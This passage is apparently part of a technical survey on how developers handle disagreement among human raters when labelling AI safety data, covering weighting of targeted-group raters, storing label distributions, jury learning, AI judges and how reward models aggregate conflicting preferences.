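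One argument for giving members of targeted groups more weight is that they may recognise a coded insult that sounds innocent to others, or know that their community now uses an old slur as a friendly greeting. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a community review of AI's harms to queer people, described raters who knew little about queer culture and labelled drag performances and queer health discussions as harmful. The philosophical basis for this argument is standpoint theory, which holds that marginalised people often understand their own social circumstances better than others do, as *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) explains. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adds that this advantage depends on the context, can be tested, and requires active engagement with the issues, which group membership makes more likely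 but doesn't guarantee.

The fairness argument would hold even if members of the targeted group had no special knowledge. People who live beside a planned motorway get an extra say in the decision because they will hear the traffic, whether or not they understand roads.

The arguments from knowledge and fairness can lead to different decisions. If knowledge is the reason for extra weight, a well-informed outsider deserves it too. The developer could also explain an insult's coded meaning to the other raters and ask them again. If the explanation changes their answers, the members of the targeted group don't need extra weight. If the other raters understand the insult and still think it harmless, the dispute is about how much the offence matters, and fairness is the only reason left to side with the members.

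Fairness also requires the developer to consider who would be harmed. With the wedding jokes, this is mainly the friend, who constantly jokes about deafness, and two deaf strangers can only stand in for the friend. Raters should also say how much the content would hurt them personally. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, found that most raters scored harm to themselves lower than harm to others. The gap among Black raters was nearly a third of the gap among white raters, so how much groups appear to differ can depend on which question raters are asked.

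### How members' ratings differ

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated every one of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and the rest mentioned neither.

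On average, the pools differed very little. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's, so if LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the third pool would call 19.3% toxic. The African American pool's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from the third pool's, though African American raters were more likely to see threats and slightly less likely to see insults. The statistical model behind these comparisons had only three terms, so it can't have included an effect for each rater and probably overstates how certain the small differences are.

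The pools differed more on individual comments. Their average ratings were at least one point apart, on a four-point scale, for about 12% of comments, and members gave the more lenient ratings about as often as the stricter ones. One comment pointed out that a news story hadn't mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the third pool did. Another comment, which mocked the habit of calling white attackers mentally ill instead of terrorists, was rated toxic by all five raters in the third pool and by no African American rater. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they illustrate the disagreements but don't show how common they are.

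Some of that 12% must be due to chance. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five raters from the same pool would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. Raters agree more closely than that on many comments, so chance probably doesn't explain everything, but Goyal and colleagues didn't measure its share. They also report that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of those with no gap. That 71% is only slightly higher than the share among all the comments, which was two thirds because of how the researchers sampled them.

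For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had three members and three non-members of the targeted group rate each of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Members and non-members gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts. Non-members saw harm more often, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jewish people and Black people, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. Chance would produce some disagreement even if members and non-members judged posts alike. If four in five raters would judge each post the same way, two panels of three from a single pool would reach different majority labels on 19% of posts.

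*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) is a larger analysis, covering about 136,000 ratings of social media posts. It compared members of 29 groups with other raters on posts about the members' own group. Members of ten groups rated significantly more hate than other raters did, and members of six rated significantly less. Most differences were mild, but those for transgender people were large and frequent. Giving members more weight therefore doesn't always make an assistant stricter.

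### Training on members' ratings

Suvarna and colleagues tested whether the source of the labels matters by training the same language model three times and testing it on 669 posts. It matched the labels of members of the targeted groups 75.2% of the time when trained on members' labels, 74.9% when trained on the majority label from members and non-members together, and 72.3% when trained on non-members' labels. The first two results differ by two posts. Testing against members' labels also favoured the model trained on them. The combined labels may have done well because members made up half of every panel, which is rare in ordinary datasets.

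Fleisig and colleagues try to predict how members of a targeted group would rate an item when few of them have rated it. They used a dataset of online comments with five ratings each, from 0 (not offensive) to 4, along with the raters' demographics and their answers to survey questions about online content. One model predicts a person's rating from the comment and a short description of that person. A second model identifies the groups that the comment targets. Together, the models estimate how raters from those groups would score the comment.

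The estimates missed the targeted group's average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. The better model also saw the raters' other traits and survey answers, so this doesn't show that group membership itself is informative. Across all raters, the typical error was 0.88 with the text alone, and adding only a person's race didn't change it. Adding either all the demographic traits or only the survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find comments on which group members may disagree with the majority, so that the developer can collect more ratings from that community or ask a person to decide. They don't want predictions to replace recruiting group members.

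### When members disagree

Members of a group rarely all agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQ and women raters about 100 posts for each of three slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed. Between six and nine raters judged each slur, answering questions such as whether its use was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post. Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the questions, was between 0.06 and 0.21. Better context would probably have raised it, because the raters had no information about the author and some posts used the word in an unrelated sense, such as British slang for cigarettes. Raters often changed their answers about reporting a post depending on whether they imagined that the author belonged to the group. An assistant doesn't belong to any of these groups, so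 the raters' labels for posts by members can't show whether an assistant may use the same word.

Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to the targeted group isn't enough to make someone's label a gold standard. Members disagree with each other, which is a reason to avoid letting one or two speak for the whole group and to record how far they were split. Non-members also disagree, so disagreement among members is no reason to prefer non-members' labels.

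The members a developer can recruit may also be unusual. In an abstract published by the research centre CEPPA (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls the basic claims of standpoint theory "entirely unobjectionable" but sees a problem in applying them through deference. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò describes a journalist who offered to hand over a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". According to a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, deferring by default can work against marginalised groups' interests, especially in elite spaces. The raters in Chance's study came from networks of AI researchers, and 61% of those who answered the first survey never finished the task. The researchers didn't aim for a representative sample, but a developer who treated those raters' answers as the community's view would make the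 mistake Táíwò describes.

### Who belongs, and who is targeted

Developers usually rely on raters to report which groups they belong to. Some people may falsely claim an identity to get paid work, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves. Categories can also be too crude. Goyal's team placed each rater in only one pool, so a Black lesbian could count as African American or LGBTQ but not both.

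Group membership is also an imperfect sign of what someone will notice. Sap's raters differed much more by their racial attitudes than by their race when they judged anti-Black posts. A developer that wants knowledgeable raters can test them, for instance with a short quiz on coded phrases. If its goal is fairness, it has to ask who belongs to the group, but it can let another company hold that information, as Goyal's team did, and receive only pseudonymous ratings.

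The developer must also know which group an item targets. Fleisig's model identified exactly the right groups in 58 of 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, measured how such mistakes affect a toxicity model that takes both the raters' group and the targeted group into account. The model's F1 score, which combines how much toxic content it catches with how often its flags are right, was 0.65 when people identified the targets and 0.59 when software guessed them. Many requests to an assistant, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, target no group in particular, so there is no targeted group to defer to.

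### Groups with conflicting claims

Some content targets two groups at once, such as a post claiming that one religious minority threatens gay people. Fleisig and colleagues concede that their method may work poorly on statements that set groups against each other. If members of both groups call the post harmful, their labels don't conflict. If they disagree, neither argument for giving targeted groups more weight shows which group's labels should count more, because each group may know something the other doesn't and each may be hurt.

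Groups that are not marginalised could also ask for deference. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) studied supporters and opponents of vaccination. People flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of those aimed at the other, with no difference in this bias between the two camps. The study suggests that group members' judgments reflect partiality as well as knowledge. A developer could restrict deference to groups with a history of discrimination, which fits standpoint theory, but would then have to decide which groups qualify.

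Non-members aren't neutral judges either. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that raters were slightly more likely to label a post hate speech if it was about a group they considered competent. Partiality among members is therefore a better reason to combine their ratings with other people's than to ignore them.

### The cost to the raters

Asking people to rate attacks on their own group exposes them to more of those attacks. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting these raters, but say developers should at least pay them properly, warn them about the content, let them opt in and provide mental-health support. Participants in *Queering the Audits* said that queer raters in hostile places can't safely explain why the work distresses them.

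Goyal and colleagues limited raters' exposure to toxic comments by drawing only 30% of the comments from those that Perspective API scored above 0.6 for toxicity. They also told raters how the study would use their identities and gave them a chatroom for support. However, the limit depends on Perspective API's scores, and some comments that only group members found toxic scored below 0.6.

Replacing members of targeted groups with a language model would spare them the work, but models are poor substitutes. Giorgi and colleagues gave a model the demographic profile of each human rater and had it label the same posts. Among humans, 900 of 1,950 combinations of rater trait and targeted group showed a significant difference, compared with 65 for the model. Where both showed a significant difference, the direction and strength of the model's bias barely correlated with those of the people it imitated.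 *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models also have their own tendencies, and that most were less likely to label comments about gay people as hateful.

### Four rules for the wedding jokes

Suppose the ten raters now say whether the wedding jokes are harmful. Both deaf raters say yes, and so do two of the eight hearing raters. A developer could give the deaf raters more influence by using a separate pool, in which only group members' ratings count. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of African American English, used this method to label the emotions in 875 posts. Alternatively, the developer could give each group equal weight, lower the share of objections needed for a harmful label, or let any group member veto a harmless label. The table applies these rules to the panel and to two variations.

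| Rule | Both deaf raters and 2 of 8 others object | One deaf rater and 2 of 8 others object | No deaf raters and 4 of 8 others object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40%, not harmful | 30%, not harmful | 40%, not harmful |
| Separate pool | 100%, harmful | 50%, tie | 0%, not harmful |
| Equal weight per group | 62.5%, harmful | 37.5%, not harmful | 25%, not harmful |
| Threshold of 25% of all raters | 40%, harmful | 30%, harmful | 40%, harmful |
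| Veto by any member | Harmful | Harmful | Not harmful |

Equal weight averages the two groups' shares, so the first result is (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%. Each deaf rater moves the score by 25 points and each hearing rater by 6.25, so one deaf rater's change of mind reverses the label. Suppose half of all deaf people and a quarter of hearing people would object, so that the true score is 37.5%. A panel of two deaf and eight hearing raters would still label the jokes harmful 24% of the time. With ten deaf raters, that rate falls to 11%. A developer should recruit more members of the targeted group before giving them more weight.

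More generally, the score is

score = w × (share of members who object) + (1 − w) × (share of others who object)

where w is the weight on members. Majority vote is a case of this too, with w = 0.2, because two of the ten raters happen to be deaf. Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of formula for any number of groups. They apply it to a model's predictions of how each group would rate an item, so a developer can change the weights without retraining the model. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) similarly suggests a weighted average that can give more importance to people whom a message targets directly.

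A lower threshold is easier to apply because the developer doesn't need to know who the raters are. But it gives more weight to every objection, including those from people outside the targeted group. In the table's last column, it labels the jokes harmful although no deaf rater objects. If non-members often see harm that members don't, as they did in Suvarna's study, a lower threshold would make that problem worse.

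When any member of the targeted group can veto a "harmless" label, the label depends on how many members the developer recruits. If 10% of deaf people would object to a joke, the chance that at least one objects is 19% with two deaf raters and 65% with ten. Recruiting more members would lead to more "harmful" labels even if the group's opinion stayed the same. The developer can avoid this by sending an item for review when one member objects, without letting that objection decide the label.

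The formula also shows how much the choice of weight matters. If both deaf raters object, the jokes are labelled harmful for any w above one third. If only one objects, no weight produces that label, because even w = 1 gives only a tie. Gupta and colleagues warn that someone could choose weights that favour an already privileged group, and they ask developers to disclose the weights they use. Developers could also publish the weight at which each label would flip, so that readers can see which labels depend on the choice.

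## Keeping the distribution of labels

Each of the four rules for the wedding jokes reduces ten ratings to one label. A developer can instead record that four of the ten raters called the jokes harmful, train a model to predict that about 40% of such raters would, and decide later what to do about a 40% prediction. This changes what the dataset stores, what the model trains on and how the developer reports results.

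### Storing every rating

Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions for systems that predict how people's labels vary, uses one workable format. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. For every item, the data list each rater's code and rating. In one example, four people rated how sarcastic a reply was, from 1 to 6, and gave 1, 3, 1 and 2. You can calculate the shares from these ratings (50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3). The raters' ages and genders are in a separate file.

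Releasing individual ratings can take very little work, because many developers already have them. *Diverging Preferences* collected no new ratings. With help from the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it released the individual ratings for labels previously published only in combined form.

Rater codes and traits also let a developer report errors by group. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a standard model to score comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average, with an average of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. A developer who looked only at the overall average would not know that the model predicted Black raters' scores less accurately.

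### Training on shares

To train on shares, the developer uses the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of raters who chose option k, and qₖ is the share that the model predicts. With two options, this is the same loss that a reward model minimises when raters split over a comparison. The table shows the calculation for the wedding jokes, which 60% of raters called "not harmful" and 40% "harmful". A majority label treats that split as 100% to 0%.

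| Predicted share for "not harmful" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the 60/40 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the shares, a prediction of 99% costs nearly three times as much as one that matches the raters' split.

Gordon and colleagues object that designers often need more than the share of raters who chose each label. A prediction that 40% of raters would call the jokes harmful doesn't show whether those raters are deaf, or why they object. To show that, a model has to predict individual people's ratings.

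### One prediction for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one model with a separate small output layer, or head, for each rater. The earlier layers are shared and learn from all the ratings. Each head learns only from one person's ratings, so a post with three ratings trains three heads. For a new post, every head makes a prediction, and the developer can count the predictions as votes or measure their spread. Muhumuza and colleagues later used this design on HateXplain.

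The first test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three ratings per post. Measured against the majority label, the model with separate heads had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, and a model trained on majority labels had 57.3. The model with separate heads was right more often when it flagged a post (59% against 50%), but it caught fewer hateful posts (60% against 69%). A developer who minds missed harm more than false alarms might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

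Heads also need plenty of ratings. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, with 82 raters, the model with heads beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions. Some raters had fewer than 100 ratings, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 ratings, the model with heads did better on four emotions, but the ranges of the two models' scores still largely overlapped.

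On the Gab data, the spread of the heads' votes matched real disagreement more closely than the ordinary model's confidence did. The spread averaged 0.170 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, on a measure that cannot exceed 0.25. A moderation team could therefore send posts with a wide spread to a person. The extra heads added about two minutes to a 20-minute training run. The predicted votes could still be badly wrong. All the raters labelled one post in praise of being a Nazi as hateful, but only 44% of the heads did.

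### Choosing a jury

In most crowdsourced datasets, each person rates too few items to train a separate head for them. Gordon and colleagues worked with 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only 20. They borrowed a method from film recommendation, which predicts what someone will like partly from the tastes of similar people. Their model combines numerical descriptions of the comment, the rater, and each group the rater belongs to.

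The person who runs the system then chooses whose predicted ratings count:

1. They fill twelve seats by trait, for example four Black women, four white men and four people of any background.
2. The system draws matching raters from the dataset and predicts how each would score the comment.
3. It averages the twelve predictions, repeats the draw many times, and reports the median jury's score.

The system can also look for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose it predicts that 80% of deaf raters and 30% of hearing raters would call the wedding jokes harmful. A jury with four deaf members would cast 47% of its votes for "harmful" on average, and one with five would cast 51%, so replacing one hearing member with a deaf member would reverse the verdict.

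The jury model's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. A version given only raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. The gap in error between Asian and Black raters nearly closed, with errors of 0.62 and 0.65. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the jury model's predicted averages were off by 0.27 points and the standard model's by 0.41.

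Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's own pool, and they changed 14% of classifications. Part of that change may come from the model rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison is with a standard classifier. The jurors never see the comment. The model predicts their ratings with an average error of 0.61, which is large when one point separates "non-toxic" from "slightly toxic". A jury can also contain only people who have already rated something in the dataset.

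### The 2025 competition

Leonardelli and colleagues organised a competition that tested newer versions of both ideas. Teams predicted the share of raters who would choose each answer, each rater's answer, or both. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None was about harm, whereas the 2023 edition included hate speech and misogyny.

The three systems that best predicted the share of raters choosing each label all predicted individual raters' labels first and then added up the results. The winner gave a large language model as many of a rater's past labels as would fit in the prompt, then asked how that person would label the new item. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which used ten past labels per rater. Past labels improved the winning system's predictions a lot and demographic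 traits hardly at all, though nationality and ethnicity helped one team's smaller model. Orlikowski and colleagues had likewise found that a model learned more from a rater's identification number than from their traits.

Predicting one person's judgement remained hard. On irony, where 506 people supplied the ratings, the winner got a given rater's label wrong 28.9% of the time. Always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether any system can predict the labels of a rater it wasn't trained on.

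### Testing a system against split labels

Accuracy against the majority label is a poor test of such systems. Suppose 55% of people would call a response safe. A model that predicts 100% counts as right and one that predicts 48% counts as wrong, although the first is off by 45 points and the second by 7. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose AUC was 0.95 under the usual test and 0.73 when dissenting raters' labels were also counted. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

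Tests of a model's confidence have the same flaw. A model is usually called well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used sentence pairs with 100 ratings each to apply this test to a perfect predictor of human opinion, which gave each label the share of people who had chosen it. The predictor's top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its confidence was lower wherever people disagreed. This gave it a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. A standard adjustment cut the ordinary model's error to 0.03 but barely moved its predictions towards the human shares.

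A better test compares the predicted shares with the real ones:

1. **Collect many ratings for a small test set.** With only a few ratings per item, the observed shares are too rough to show whether a prediction is wrong.
2. **Measure the distance between the shares.** For two options, this is the gap in percentage points. On a rating scale, the measure should also count how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gives a response 5 out of 5, predicting 4 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1. The competition used the Wasserstein distance, which makes this allowance. It had dropped cross-entropy, which gives a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split a worse score (0.67) than a 70% prediction on a unanimous item (0.36).
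3. **Check separately whether the system finds the divided items.** Predicting 80% harmful when the true share is 20% gets the amount of disagreement right and the opinion wrong.
4. **Compare with a trivial guess and with people.** The trivial guess might be 50/50 for every item. For the human standard, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 ratings and measured how far their shares fell from the full set.
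5. **Break the results down by group.** *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* suggests measuring "minority regret", or how much worse a minority fares than it would with a model aligned to its own preferences.

### AI judges and reasoning models

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models that compare or score responses. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether a judge with a widely used prompt treats divided pairs differently from clear ones. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73.8% of pairs where raters' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, so the judge was slightly less likely to name a winner when preferences diverged, as it should be. Naming a winner on a divided pair isn't always a mistake, since three raters may have outvoted one, but the judge's verdicts on MultiPref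 don't show that anyone disagreed.

A judge's preferences on prompts that divide raters matter when a developer has chosen a consistent policy for contested requests. When one response complied, the other refused and raters disagreed, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. It also favoured refusals that recommended professional help over plainer ones. For vague requests, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant. The researchers recommend removing divided prompts from general benchmarks. That is fair to models with a consistent policy, but it also removes many questions about harm, which a developer would then have to test separately.

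Models trained on reasoning problems may be even worse at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. The models predicted what share of people would give each label in data on hate speech, emotions and chatbot responses. On items where at least a third of raters were in the minority, the reasoning-trained models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of matched comparisons. The table shows the average gap between predicted and human shares, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no examples.

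| Data | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, told to reason step by step | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses (HelpSteer2) | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Positive emotions | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotions | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 22 | 19 | 25 |

Ordinary models improved when told to reason, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The reasoning-trained models usually fell between ordinary models with and without that instruction, and on randomly chosen items they matched the shares more closely in 62% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model focused on the labelling guidelines and reasoned as if everyone would apply them alike, while the ordinary model took into account people's different backgrounds.

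No model in the table did well. Because the minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, a system that answered 50% every time would never be more than 17 points off. Asking a model for a percentage worked far better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. Small models trained on thousands of human ratings often beat the large ones, so a developer who needs to predict disagreement still needs people to rate some of the data.

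AI judges do better at predicting an average. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support users' control over their own decisions, for instance by asking clarifying questions. The AI judge was OpenAI's o3. To check it, 468 people scored 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between the judge and the mean human score, and 0.32 between single raters and the mean of the others. The comparison is reasonably fair because both the judge and the individual raters are compared with an average. When the researchers read the cases where people and the judge differed, they tended to agree with the judge. But a judge can match the mean exactly and still miss how the raters disagreed. For example, if half the raters give 10 and half give 0, a judge that gives 5 matches the mean but doesn't show the disagreement.

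### Keeping variation for its own sake

Most of this research treats disagreement as useful information, for example for finding posts that need a human moderator. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself") argues that developers should preserve differences between raters even when doing so doesn't improve a model, because those differences express the plurality of human values. On this view, a dataset that turns a 60/40 split into one label misrepresents the people whose values the assistant should reflect.

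One objection is that many ratings express no lasting view. The *HumanAgencyBench* results are consistent with this, as is the evidence that people often contradict their own earlier answers. Random answers also distort the share of raters who choose each label. If one rater in ten clicks at random between two options, a response that everyone else finds harmless will appear harmful to 5% of raters. The paper agrees that developers should remove errors but concedes that errors are hard to tell from real differences. Its case is therefore stronger for storing every rating than for training on the raw shares. A developer who stores each rating with a rater code can remove careless ones later, whereas training on raw shares teaches the model the careless answers too.

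A second objection is that a product must act one way. Whatever share the model predicts, the assistant either tells the wedding jokes or doesn't. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* accepts that a single decision is often unavoidable and suggests that the system record the opposing views with it. Jury learning also responds to this objection, by making someone state whose ratings decided the matter. Sometimes the assistant could instead ask whether the friend enjoys such jokes from other people, which might satisfy raters on both sides. Developers who rely on AI judges may discourage such questions, since the judges scored clarifying questions lower.

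The privacy objection is harder to answer. Two of the 2025 competition's datasets had only four raters each, and the organisers released the raters' ages, genders, nationalities and education along with written explanations of their labels. A colleague could probably recognise them from these details. Large pools don't remove the risk. Of the 11,262 people in Gordon's test data, 54 were conservative Hispanic men, and adding age, education and parenthood could narrow that to one person. The jury interface shows each juror's background and every rating they gave, and the model predicts how that person would rate comments they never saw. Few raters probably expected this when they agreed to label 20 comments.

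A developer can reduce the risk by replacing names with random codes, publishing ages in broad bands and leaving out traits that few raters share. But the rarest traits often belong to the people whose dissent a majority vote hides. If a pool has only two deaf raters and both object, publishing who is deaf could expose them, but leaving it out would hide that both deaf raters objected. The developer could keep that field private and run other researchers' analyses on request, or recruit enough deaf raters to publish a result for the group.

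## Training reward models on conflicting preferences

Even if a developer keeps every rating, a standard reward model gives each response a single score. When raters want different things, training combines their conflicting choices into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which ranking results. Its term "hidden context" means anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater is.

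### How the cautious answer wins

Suppose a user asks how to stop taking a prescribed sedative at home, and the model drafts a full answer with a detailed schedule for reducing the dose, a cautious answer that gives general information and advises seeing a doctor, and a refusal. Sixty percent of raters rank the responses in that order. The other 40% think a schedule from a chatbot is dangerous and rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

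Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the number of other responses a rater ranks below it, averaged over raters.

| Response | Beats full | Beats cautious | Beats refusal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
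| Cautious | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The cautious answer wins, although 60% of raters prefer the full one.

The reason lies in how training sets the scores. It moves each response's score until the wins that the formula predicts for it, added up over the other responses, equal the wins it actually received. The predicted total rises with the score, and does so in the same way for every response, so the response with more actual wins ends up with the higher score. In this example, the cautious answer ends up 0.31 above the full answer and 1.55 above the refusal. Those scores give the following predictions:

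| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Full against cautious | 60% | 42% |
| Full against refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Cautious against refusal | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is about 18 points off, but the totals are right. For the full answer, 0.42 and 0.78 add up to 1.2.

If the data contain no refusals, the full answer wins, scoring 0.41 above the cautious one. No rater ranks the refusal first, but including it can change the winner, because raters always prefer the cautious answer to the refusal and prefer the full answer to the refusal only 60% of the time. If the developer samples responses at random for comparison, the winner switches from the full answer to the cautious one when refusals make up more than a fifth of the responses.

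*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, describes a related problem. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as a separate candidate. If the model drafted four versions of the full answer, one cautious answer and one refusal, refusals would make up only a sixth of the responses, and the full answer would win even though no rater had changed their mind.

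The last stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the assistant's final probability of giving a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the three responses start equally likely, the assistant gives the cautious answer 51% of the time when β is 1 and 82% of the time when β is 5. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that with no penalty, the assistant would always give the response with the highest Borda score.

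### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses appearing equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that always won would otherwise have no finite score. In their simulation, which described each option by a single number, the learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

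Real preference data are much sparser than the example. Each response normally appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues pointed out, so the reward model has to generalise from raters' choices on similar requests. The Borda result therefore indicates what training tends to favour, but the exact scores in the example would not appear in practice.

The proof also assumes that the labels reflect individual raters' choices. The labels can be the share of raters who prefer each response, separate ratings, or one rating per pair from a randomly chosen rater, which is equivalent over many pairs. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair first. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The full answer wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. If a developer switched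 from majority labels to shares, perhaps to respect the 40%, the assistant would give the cautious answer instead of the full one.

In *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026), the voting rule depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so a developer can choose a different rule by choosing a different loss. Few developers seem to think of the loss this way.

### For and against the compromise

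There is a good case for choosing the cautious answer, because no rater ranks it last, whereas 40% rank the full answer last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority loves and a minority strongly opposes. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

A second objection is that comparisons show which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

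When users disagree, no training method can determine from comparisons alone which response is better on average, because comparisons don't record how strongly each user prefers one response. Suppose half of users prefer an answer to a refusal and half prefer the refusal. If the answer is worth 3 points more than the refusal to the first half and 1 point less to the second, answering produces an average gain of 1 point. If it is worth 1 point more to the first half and 3 points less to the second, answering produces an average loss of 1 point. The comparisons are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer needs some measure of strength, such as a rating scale or the "slightly" and "significantly" better options in MultiPref.

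Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters' deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others, as often happens with borderline requests.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If more than a third of the raters who prefer the full answer claimed to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's score would fall below 1.2 and the full answer would win. This is more likely with a public feedback button, where users can coordinate, than with hired raters who judge a few dozen unrelated pairs.

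### One score on divided pairs

*Diverging Preferences*, which sorted the causes of split ratings, also tested how reward models score responses that raters disagree about. It trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 held-out pairs. One type of model learned to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, and 0.86 points when most raters called the pair a tie. Training an assistant with this model would push it towards one response nearly as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

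The researchers then tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could at least identify the pairs that divided annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC used to test toxicity classifiers. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair is ranked as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority label didn't help.

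Part of the explanation is that the gap between two single scores can't distinguish hesitant raters from firmly divided ones.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

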